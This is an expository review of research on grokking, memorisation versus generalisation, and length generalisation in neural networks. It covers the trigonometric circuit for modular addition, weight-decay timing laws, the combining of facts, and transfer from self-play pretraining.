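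The wait depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a task about combining permutations, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table in the training set, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves tended to rise together. On some operations, the network never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised its examples, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table.

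In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a simpler network whose internal workings they could analyse. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon fitted these pairs, but its accuracy on the nearly 9,000 held-out pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, that accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent.

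### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by turning them into angles:

1. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/P, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. It treats b in the same way.
2. The attention and feed-forward parts add the two angles, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines.
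3. Each candidate answer c gets a score, which is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P) over the frequencies that the network uses.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Because P is prime, this happens here only if c is the remainder when a + b is divided by P, so the right answer gets the highest score.

Take P = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. At frequency 1, the numbers become angles of about 257 and 206 degrees. Together they make 463 degrees, which is one full turn plus 103 degrees, and 103 degrees is the angle for the number 2. The scores at frequencies 1 to 3 are:

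| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency would give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. With P = 113 and k = 1, the numbers on either side of it score 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the margin, because a wrong candidate that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. For P = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail relied on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

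They confirmed the account by ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the computation was slightly harmful. The output depends on ten directions in the feed-forward layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

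*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeated this kind of check on networks trained on addition modulo 31. On average, the strongest six or seven of the 15 possible frequencies were enough to recover 95 per cent of the full test accuracy. Networks trained with a different learning rule needed about nine. A trigonometric formula fitted only to the training pairs gave the right answer for every held-out pair.

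These analyses examine networks that are already trained, so they do not explain why training produces this method. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network that can represent sines and cosines will not necessarily learn them, and argues that networks do so because of statistics of the training pairs.

### Why the rule arrives late

Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. Training therefore favours circuits that produce a lot of confidence from small weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls this property efficiency.

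A circuit that stores examples needs more weight for each new example, unlike one that computes the rule. If the linear model with shared and private features had 90 cases instead of nine, the sum of its squared weights would be ten times as large for pure memorisation, but only about a tenth larger for the solution gradient descent finds.

But that linear model learns the shared feature immediately. According to Varma and colleagues, grokking also requires the rule circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one. The network then memorises first, and weight decay later shifts it to the rule circuit, which needs smaller weights.

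To test whether memorising more examples requires larger weights, researchers trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks needed larger weights to reach a given level of confidence as the training set grew. In networks that had learned modular addition, the size of the training set did not affect how large the weights had to be.

The argument also implies a critical size for the training set, below which storing the examples is more efficient than computing the rule. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on only part of the addition table. When that part was too small, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero, although every remaining example still fitted the rule, an effect they called ungrokking. As they had predicted, the threshold was the same at different strengths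 of weight decay. They also looked for networks near the critical size that used a mixture of both circuits. At least six of 200 runs ended with partial accuracy on held-out pairs, in one case 83 per cent.

These successful predictions make the account stronger than an explanation devised afterwards, but it is incomplete. The million-step run by Power and colleagues had no weight decay. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), transformers trained without weight decay also generalised eventually, though slowly, while all those trained with it generalised within 6,000 steps. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a weaker preference of its own for efficient circuits. They also do not explain why the rule circuit develops slowly, and built that slowness into their simulation. A delay does not require circuits either, since Miller,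 O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression.

### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could go back through training and measure the two methods separately. They kept only the five key frequencies in the output to see how well the rule worked alone. Then they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on training pairs to see how well the network did from memory.

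For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training examples and made no use of the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its answers to training questions depended increasingly on those frequencies, so most of the rule formed while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, after weight decay had removed what remained of the memorised solution.

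Steady growth can produce a jump in accuracy because accuracy depends only on whether the right answer has the top score. Suppose leftover memorisation gives a wrong answer a score of 6, while the rule's score for the right answer rises steadily from 0 to 10. The network's answer stays wrong until the rule's score passes 6. If many held-out questions reach this point at about the same time, accuracy rises sharply. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derive this effect mathematically in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*.

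Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, showed the same thing in a simpler case. They trained a small network to predict whether the first three digits in a string of thirty 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. While the network was memorising, it had large weights on all thirty digits. Weight decay gradually shrank the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits, and test accuracy jumped when the last of these weights disappeared.

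*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive these measures from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone who does not yet know the rule therefore cannot use them to watch it form. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### Predicting when it happens

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorisation and generalisation, and time each separately. They timed memorisation by how long a transformer took to fit random answers containing as much information as the real ones, and generalisation by how long it took to reach 99 per cent accuracy on held-out modular division questions.

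Small transformers learned the rule faster than they could memorise the examples, and showed no delay between memorising and generalising. Larger ones did both faster, but memorisation sped up more, until the network memorised first and generalised later. Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the model size at which memorisation became faster than learning the rule had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which every repeat run showed a delay. The first size typically overestimated the second by about 48 per cent.

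On these tasks, transformers with more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers could still learn the rule without memorising them first. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight. For P = 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, so roughly 55,000 weights should be able to hold them.

Larger primes mean larger tables, which take longer to memorise. Song and Ye used formulas fitted to their measurements to calculate that, for primes above about 168, memorisation would be slower at every model size, so no size would show a consistent delay. They found no consistent delay at 193, 197 or 199, but found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191. Ten primes are a small sample, and the method needs recalibrating for each training set-up. Experiments with different depths and initial weight sizes were inconclusive.

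Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula directly to the time a network takes to generalise:

time ∝ width^−0.27 × data^−2.04 × (learning rate)^−0.50 × (weight decay)^−0.64

Here "data" is the share of the table used for training. Doubling it reduces the time by about three quarters, whereas doubling the network's width reduces it by only about a sixth. The formula explains 73 per cent of the variation across the 297 of 356 completed runs that generalised. But these were plain feed-forward networks, not transformers. Only three widths were tested, and most settings were run only once.

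In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) derive a different law, in which the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, because each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to this product. If the product is 0.001, decay alone halves the weights in about 700 steps, and halving the product doubles the time. The delay also grows with the logarithm of the factor by which the weights have to shrink. They report support from 293 runs, but their predictions for individual delays were off by 35 per cent on average.

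Pracher and colleagues found the same inverse relationship, including in a one-layer transformer. Kataria's exponents of −0.50 and −0.64 conflict with the −1 that both theories predict. This may be partly because Kataria counted from the start of training, while Truong and colleagues counted from memorisation. Pracher and colleagues note that linear models with fixed features can have the same timing, so a good fit to this law does not show that a network is building new features.

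Estimates of the weight decay needed for grokking disagree even more. Kataria proposes a threshold of about 1.0, although at some weaker settings more than half of the runs still generalised. For transformers, *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports a threshold of 0.0158, about sixty times lower, and finds that too much decay also prevents generalisation. These laws describe particular set-ups, and nobody has shown that their constants hold in others.

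### Few training sources or many

Modular addition has a single rule, and the training set can vary only in how much of the addition table it covers. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) instead varied the number of data sources. Each source was a ten-state Markov chain, which generates a sequence by choosing each state with probabilities that depend only on the previous state. Each chain had its own probabilities, and a two-layer transformer had to predict the next state.

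One way to do this is to look back at what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. If the current state is 3, and state 7 followed six of its eight earlier occurrences, the probability that 7 comes next is roughly three quarters. This works for any chain, even a new one, and the network does it using a version of the copying circuit that Olsson and colleagues described in language models. The alternative is to work out which training chain produced the sequence and use the table stored for that chain. Memorisation in this experiment means storing chains, not sequences, so it works on new sequences from a familiar chain but fails on an unfamiliar chain.

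With fewer than about 94 training chains, the network memorised them. With more, it briefly predicted from the overall frequency of each state, then jumped to the general method without memorising first. Of 64 runs at 94 chains that differed only in their random starting point, some found the general method early and the others never did.

Two interventions by Gibson and colleagues showed that this threshold depends on how fast the network memorises chains relative to how fast it learns the general circuit. More chains take longer to memorise, while the general circuit takes about the same time to learn however many there are. When the researchers slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

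When trained on between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the network learned the general method first but eventually abandoned it for stored tables. A stored table predicts a familiar chain better because the network needs only enough of the sequence to recognise the chain, whereas the general method needs enough to estimate all the chain's probabilities. Above about 7,000 chains, the network appears unable to store them usefully and should keep the general method. That figure is extrapolated from how long the general method lasted with fewer chains.

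In modular addition, memorisation and the rule both get every training answer right, so the size of the weights each needs can determine which one the model ends up using. With the chains, memorisation gives a lower training loss, so the model can end up memorising. Ordinary text is probably closer to the chains in this respect, since knowing a particular fact or author often improves predictions in a way that no general rule could.

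### From one exact rule to language

The modular-addition circuit shows that transformers trained by gradient descent can do more than store examples and interpolate between them. Nobody programmed the trigonometric method into the network, which learned it from less than a third of the table. The network also had perfect training accuracy but poor test accuracy for a long period, so a failure at one checkpoint does not show what further training would produce.

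The new cases were still close to the training cases, because each number appeared in dozens of training pairs and only the combinations were new. The rule covers only the 113 symbols, not whole numbers in general. If one number had been missing from every pair, gradient descent would never have adjusted its vector, and the network would have had no way to place it on the circle.

Language also differs from modular addition because no single rule solves the whole task. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many kinds of circuit, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which develop at different speeds. The sharp transition in modular addition depends on the memorising solution developing much faster than the general one, so a language model could learn many rules without any visible jump. Researchers have since looked for similar delays in models that combine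 two facts and in language-model pre-training.

The delay in grokking depends on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) controlled the overall size of the weights to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. A model may therefore be learning a rule even if it improves on training and test data together.

The essayist Gwern suggests using the phenomenon deliberately in large models. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026) proposes training a model with perhaps 100 trillion weights on a small but varied collection of text, with strong regularisation and a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. Gwern hopes that such a model would memorise little and find more general solutions. The hypothesis is untested, and Gwern calls it speculative and suggests testing it on arithmetic and on images altered to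 fool a classifier. Gwern considers ordinary grokking impractical for a full-size language model, because the model would first have to fit its entire training text without error and then train for much longer.

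## Tests with rules and combinations kept out of training

In the modular-addition experiments, the held-out questions were new pairs of familiar numbers. Researchers can make the test harder by removing something larger from training, such as one entry of a rule, every example that combines a particular fact with others, or a whole range of tasks. If the most similar training examples would all suggest the wrong answer, interpolation cannot explain why a model gets the right one.

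### One missing entry in an XOR rule

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built such a test from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together at every time step. Gray's main rule takes the XOR of a cell and its two neighbours, so the cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. The rule is a table with eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict how a row of 101 cells develops, but left predictions for one of the eight patterns out of the loss, so the models had no direct supervision on it.

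Suppose the missing pattern is 110, for which the right answer is 0. These are the other seven:

| Cells that differ from 110 | Patterns | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010, 100, 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 000, 011, 101 | 0 |
| 3 | 001 | 1 |

Changing any single cell changes the XOR, so the three patterns nearest the missing one all have the opposite answer. Suppose a similarity-based predictor gives each pattern a weight of w₁, w₂ or w₃, depending on whether it differs from the missing pattern in one, two or three cells. The wrong answer then has a total weight of 3w₁ + w₃ and the right one 3w₂. As long as nearer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones, the right answer's total can never exceed the wrong answer's. Gray proved similar results for several standard methods, including kernel regression, and all of them scored 0 per cent on the missing pattern.

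The transformers sometimes recovered the missing entry. Gray trained 10 networks on each of the eight patterns and counted a network as successful if it got at least 70 per cent of the hidden cells right. After 50 epochs, 8 of the 80 networks had succeeded, all on the same two patterns. When Gray trained networks on the other six patterns for 220 epochs, 47 of 60 succeeded. Every run succeeded on four of those patterns, but only three and four runs out of ten did on the other two.

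They could do this because the missing value affects later values that appear in the training data. For example, in the cells 01100, the middle cell and its neighbours form the pattern 110, so the model never sees the middle cell's next value. The cells on either side become 0 and 1, by rule entries that the model does see. One step later, the middle cell is the XOR of 0, the unknown value and 1. It is 1 in the training data, so the unknown value must be 0.

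Gray's transformers predicted four steps in a row, using their predicted probabilities at each step as the input to the next. An error at the second step could therefore correct the value they had assumed for the missing entry. Using an equation solver, Gray found that two time steps always contained enough information to determine the hidden values, while one never did.

Gray also used Rule D, which depends on five cells and so has 32 patterns, and kept eight of them out of training. Rule D mixes XOR with other operations, so the proof about similarity does not apply to it.

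| Training on Rule D | Accuracy on hidden patterns |
|---|---|
| Several steps, with probabilities passed on | 96.7% |
| Several steps, with each prediction rounded to 0 or 1 | 65.5% |
| One step only | 63.1% |
| Constant guess | 62.5% |

Without indirect evidence, the transformers did no better than a constant guess on the missing values, even though they saw three quarters of the table. They did not work out a rule from the entries they saw and use it to predict the rest. With indirect evidence, they inferred the missing values from their effects in all ten runs when 14 of the 32 patterns were hidden, but in none when 16 were hidden.

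The experiment refutes the claim that transformers can only answer a new input according to its similarity to the training inputs. It is weaker evidence that they discover unseen rules, because the training data determined the answer. In principle, even a table of eight adjustable numbers could recover the missing entry by gradient descent on the same multi-step predictions. Ordinary text also contains many consequences of rules it never states, such as worked calculations and experimental results. Gray considers it an open question whether this evidence is consistent enough for language models to learn the rules from it.

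### New combinations of familiar parts

Researchers have long tested neural networks on new combinations of familiar parts. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of simple commands such as "walk twice" that a network must translate into a sequence of actions. They trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, which correctly translated almost all commands withheld at random. But when the training data contained "jump" only on its own, the networks failed on nearly every longer command that included it, such as "jump twice".

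Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020) found a similar gap in transformers trained to translate English sentences into logical formulas. One test uses a noun as the object of a sentence after the model has seen it only as a subject. Accuracy was 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary held-out sentences and 16 to 35 per cent on the new combinations.

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 and changed the training instead of the architecture. They trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, so it had to work them out from examples in the prompt. Its error rate fell below 1 per cent on tests that put familiar words in new places, so the earlier failures on such tests do not reflect a fixed limit of transformers. It still failed on longer outputs and on new sentence structures.

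Gray tested networks on new pairs of arithmetic and logical operators. The model receives five whole numbers, a, b, c, d and u. It has to find two operators for which (a *first* b) *second* c = d, and then apply the second operator to the first result and u. For 5, 3, 18, 22 and 9, the operators are XOR and OR, which act on the numbers' binary digits. The model should write that 5 XOR 3 is 6 and that 6 OR 9 is 15. The seven operators make 49 ordered pairs. Gray trained networks on 48 pairs and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every pair.

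Accuracy on the withheld pair averaged 41.8 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for the best similarity-based method. The model's accuracy ranged from 9 to 73 per cent depending on which pair was withheld, and was about 90 per cent on familiar pairs. Writing out the intermediate results during training greatly improved accuracy. For XOR followed by OR, accuracy was 73 per cent with the intermediate results and 29 per cent when the model named only the operators.

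These results show partial generalisation. Gray also wrote a program that estimated each operator's table from the training examples and then tried all the pairs. On a sample of seven withheld pairs, it was right at least 99 per cent of the time. The training data therefore contained nearly all the information needed, but the transformers used only part of it.

### Combining separately learned facts

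Language models often need to combine facts that appeared in different documents. Someone who knows that Ada's teacher is Ben and that Ben was born in Leeds can say where Ada's teacher was born. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer can learn to do this in a single pass, without writing down the intermediate step.

Researchers invented 2,000 entities with 40,000 random facts about them, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all the facts. The training data also included many two-step combinations of facts, but these used only 95 per cent of the facts. The remaining 5 per cent appeared only on their own. The researchers then tested the network on new combinations of facts from the first group, and on combinations of facts from the second group, which it had never seen combined.

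The network had fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on the first test was at most 9.2 per cent. That accuracy then rose to almost 100 per cent over roughly 50 times as many steps, another case of grokking. On the second test, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues traced both results to the same circuit. The lower layers look up the first fact and produce the connecting entity, which is Ben in the example. The upper layers then look up the second fact, which requires a second copy of that fact in those layers. Training creates this copy only for facts that have served as the second step of some combination. For other facts, the network found the connecting entity but could not complete the answer because the upper layers had no copy of the second fact.

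The same account explains why the network succeeded at comparisons, such as which of two entities is older, even for facts it had never used in a comparison. The network looks up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, so it needs only one stored copy of each.

Later experiments support this explanation by removing the obstacle in two ways. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) passed the input through the same four layers several times, so that the network could use one stored copy of a fact at both steps. With two or more passes, the network learned to combine facts it had never seen combined, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer never did. The looped models could also follow longer chains of facts than those in training.

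Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept an ordinary transformer and changed its training data. They repeated each individual fact with a placeholder in front, which moved the fact to the position it would have as a second step. On a smaller set of 200 entities, the network then combined facts that had never been combined in training almost perfectly. It failed when the researchers repeated only those facts in this format, or when they removed the two-step examples. Success therefore required both two-step examples and a format that connected the uncombined facts to them. But the change also made the test easier, because those facts had already appeared in the second position during training.

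High accuracy on such tests does not guarantee that a network uses the expected circuit. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that share weights between layers. In one run, they added training examples in which the rarely combined facts served as the second step. Accuracy on the test combinations rose late, as in grokking, but the researchers could not find the connecting entity in the middle layers. Their method converts intermediate vectors into vocabulary tokens, so it could miss an entity that the network represents in another form.

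He and colleagues then trained the networks on 2,000 new facts, without any examples that combined them. Networks with the expected circuit could use a new fact almost immediately as the first step in a combination, but not as the second. The network without the circuit learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Networks with similar test scores can thus differ in what they can do with new information, and even the expected circuit was not a general method for combining facts.

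### Symbols absent from training

A rule of logic, such as concluding "B" from "if A then B" and "A", should work whatever symbols we use for its variables. Transformers often fail to apply such rules when the symbols are tokens that never occurred in training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proved that, in a simplified setting, transformers can recognise patterns in unseen symbols if training used enough different symbols, but that copying an unseen symbol into the answer is harder.

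Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found another cause of failure. A transformer has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it uses these vectors to compute the probabilities of the next token. If a token never occurs, training only ever lowers its probability. Once the probabilities of two such tokens, i and j, are close to zero, one step of gradient descent with weight decay changes the difference between their vectors Wᵢ and Wⱼ to approximately

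new difference = (1 − ηλ)(Wᵢ − Wⱼ)

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. The difference shrinks at every step, until the vectors are nearly identical and the model can hardly tell the two symbols apart. In many transformers, the same vectors also represent the tokens in the input, which makes the problem worse.

To test this, Lazić and colleagues trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems with written-out reasoning and kept 100 tokens out of training. The standard model failed even when only one symbol in a problem was new. Adding a mechanism for copying tokens from the prompt, and training with 9,600 different symbols, largely solved that case, but the model still failed when all the symbols were new. When the researchers instead froze all the token vectors at their random starting values, so that they could not become similar, the models solved problems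 made entirely of new symbols. The failure therefore came largely from the vectors, since the model's logical procedure worked on new symbols when their vectors were distinct.

The same convergence occurs in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 tokens that their developers deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, the average similarity between the vectors for unused tokens was 0.78, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, it was 0.24 compared with 0.01. When fine-tuned on logic problems, the smallest model took about 5,000 steps to reach 90 per cent accuracy with the unused tokens as symbols, and under 500 with letters or adjectives. The problem is less common in everyday use because a tokeniser usually splits an unfamiliar name into familiar pieces.

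### Tasks outside the training range

In studies of in-context learning, researchers can also leave out tasks by restricting the range that appears in training prompts. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used linear functions of ten numbers. Each task has ten hidden weights, which form an arrow of length 1 in ten-dimensional space. The prompt contains up to 50 input-output examples, and the transformer has to predict the output for a new input.

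During training, every arrow lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction. When this angle was less than about 120 degrees, the transformer did well on new tasks from the training range and worse outside it. Above that, it did about equally well on tasks in all directions, including those nearly opposite the fixed one. With noise in the examples, the change came at about 135 degrees.

An ideal predictor for the training range would assume that every task came from that range, so it would choose the closest permitted arrow even when the examples in the prompt fitted one outside the range. The transformers generalised further because they did not fit the training range that closely. Above the threshold, their accuracy was similar to that of ordinary least squares, a standard statistical method that makes no assumption about the direction.

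However, a training limit of 120 degrees includes about 94 per cent of all possible directions, because in ten dimensions most directions are close to a right angle from any given one. The transformers therefore extended their method only to the most distant 6 per cent. The results for narrower ranges are more impressive. With a limit of 45 degrees, which includes less than 1 per cent of directions, the models already did somewhat better outside the range than the ideal predictor, although far from perfectly.

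### Learning from machine-made sequences

The most extreme of these tests removes all natural data from training. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two transformers together from random weights. The generator wrote short computer programs whose output was sequences of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and the learner trained to predict the next byte. The researchers then tested the learner, without further training, on text, images, sound and DNA, all converted to bytes.

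The researchers reward the generator for writing programs that produce useful training sequences. To calculate the reward, they take the learner's gradient on a new sequence and the overall change in its weights since halfway through the run so far. The reward is the size of an adjusted dot product of the two, so it is high when the learner can still learn from the sequence and what it would learn is related to what it has been learning recently. Rewarding the generator for sequences that are hard to predict would not work, because random noise is the hardest to predict and the learner can learn nothing from it.

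The loss here is in bits per byte, and guessing all 256 values with equal probability gives 8. These are the results for groups of four learners with a million weights each, compared with learners trained on random programs:

| Test data | Random programs | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Source code in C | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
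| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Memorisation cannot explain these gains, because the models never trained on text, pictures or genes. But their absolute performance was modest. Predicting text from English character frequencies alone would give a loss of between 4 and 5 bits, and these small models did worse than that. The DNA file uses only eight symbols, so guessing uniformly among them would give a loss of 3 bits. The models trained on random programs reached about 3 bits, and those trained by self-play reached a somewhat lower loss.

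Cowsik and colleagues think that the learner picks up general regularities such as copying, repetition and nested structure. Its in-context learning supports this, since after enough examples in the prompt it could reverse strings and look up items in a list with almost 100 per cent accuracy. It also learned to add two bytes modulo 256, getting the lower binary digits right after about four examples and the higher ones after about eight. Some of the generated programs produced related patterns, such as Fibonacci sequences, so training may have covered parts of these tasks.

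Performance improved steadily with more computation, at rates similar to those for training on natural data. The final level of performance may still differ, because self-play cannot supply facts about the world. Tel Aviv University made the same point when it announced the work, according to Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026). The researchers used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so those two tests were not completely independent of training. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights.

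The structure of the artificial data affects what transfers. On text and code, models trained on sequences from randomly generated grammars did better than models trained by self-play, but they did worse on images, music and speech. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) takes the idea of random grammars further by generating a new artificial language for every training sequence. Memorising any one language doesn't help, so the model can lower its loss only by working out the current language from the tokens so far.

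Self-play also reduced the amount of natural data that models needed in later training. A model with 24.4 million weights that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of recorded sound to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that began with random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. These figures exclude the computation spent on self-play, and the difference in loss between the two kinds of model had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

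## Tests on inputs longer than any seen in training

Adding two 60-digit numbers follows the same rule as adding two 20-digit numbers but takes more steps. A researcher can therefore train a model on inputs up to some length and test it on longer ones without changing the rule. The researcher does not have to choose which part of the rule to leave out of training, as Gray did with one entry of the XOR table. Researchers call success on the longer inputs length generalisation.

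Generalising to longer inputs also matters in practice, because long examples are rare. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of examples falls steeply with length in collections of formal proofs and of solutions to mathematics problems.

### Early failures

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned four language models, with 244 million to 64 billion weights, on parity, which here means deciding whether a whole string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. They trained the models on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on strings of 3 to 40. All four models failed in much the same way outside the training lengths, and the largest did little better than the smallest. The models also failed on longer versions of a second task, working out the final value of a variable in a short program. Changing settings such as the learning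 rate hardly affected accuracy at the training lengths but greatly affected it at other lengths, so ordinary held-out tests did not predict how well a model would do at those other lengths.

Around the same time, Delétang and colleagues compared several types of network on tasks of this kind. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary, could compute parity on strings longer than any seen in training, but transformers could not.

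### Untrained positions and diluted attention

Many transformers mark the order of tokens by adding a learned vector for each position. If the training inputs end at position 50, gradient descent never adjusts the vector for position 51 to suit the task. Schemes that record the distance between two tokens have the same problem with distances that never occurred in training. One remedy is to number the positions in each training example from a random starting point, so all the vectors get some training.

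Longer inputs also dilute attention. Suppose one token is relevant and its attention score is higher by s than the scores of the other n − 1 tokens. Its share of the attention is then

eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

With s = 5, this share is 89 per cent among 20 tokens, 43 per cent among 200 and 7 per cent among 2,000. A gap that was large enough in training can therefore be too small on longer inputs. Multiplying all the scores by the logarithm of n solves this in principle, because eˢ becomes nˢ, which outgrows n whenever s is above 1. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes this scaling in its theory.

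### Separate solutions for separate lengths

A transformer may also learn each length as a separate task. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured this with more than 200,000 training runs, mostly on adding a sequence of numbers modulo m. They searched for the smallest training set from which a network could learn the task, and defined a sharing factor:

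κ = (examples needed to learn each length separately, added up) / (examples needed to learn all the lengths together)

κ is above 1 if training on one length helps with the others, about 1 if each length needs its own solution, and below 1 if the lengths interfere with one another.

For transformers, κ was about 1 or less in every format. It was lowest, at 0.28, when they wrote out the running totals, even though they needed the fewest examples in that format. With sums taken modulo 5, a transformer needed about 30 examples to learn sequences of exactly ten numbers, and about as many for sequences of exactly five. To learn all lengths from two to ten together, it needed about 1,100, several times the total that nine separate transformers, one for each length, would have needed.

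Recurrent networks had sharing factors far above 1, whether they gave only the final answer or a running total after each number. They also needed less data than transformers. A transformer needed 549 examples to learn parity from final answers alone for strings of up to 10 bits, and could not learn it for strings of up to 20 bits. A recurrent network learned it for strings of up to 20 bits from 64 examples.

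Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks process a sequence. A recurrent network must combine each new token with a fixed-size summary of the earlier ones, which favours learning one update that works at every step. A transformer can go back to the whole input each time, so it doesn't have to learn a reusable step. The networks with high sharing factors also extended to longer sequences. Recurrent networks lost both advantages when they had to read the whole input before writing the running totals, probably because their summary could not hold it all. The tasks were small and artificial, so the size of the gap may not carry over to language.

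### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

On some tasks, transformers can handle longer inputs than any they saw in training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers, and the models were almost perfect on sequences of 100. To explain which tasks generalise to longer inputs, the researchers used RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations match what transformer layers do easily. A RASP-L program can apply a function at every position or gather information from earlier positions that meet a condition, but it has no loops and can do almost no arithmetic on positions.

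Their conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to extend to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer could do the task at every length.
- The task has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only at the training lengths.

Transformers trained to copy strings of up to 40 symbols with no repeats, such as "a c d b", copied strings of 50 perfectly. Because each symbol appears only once, the model can search the original string for the symbol it has just written, then write the one that follows it. This is the copying circuit that Olsson and colleagues described, and it works at any length.

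Copying a string by finding the last copied symbol in the original and writing the symbol that follows it fails when symbols repeat. In "a b a a b", for example, "a" is followed by "b" in two places and by "a" in another. Matching the last five symbols instead of one has the same problem on longer strings, because two letters make only 32 different runs of five, so every string of more than 36 symbols contains some run twice. A reliable method has to match positions, copying the 17th symbol of the original into the 17th place of the copy, and the distance between those places changes with the length of the string. Transformers trained on strings of two repeating symbols failed on strings longer than those in training.

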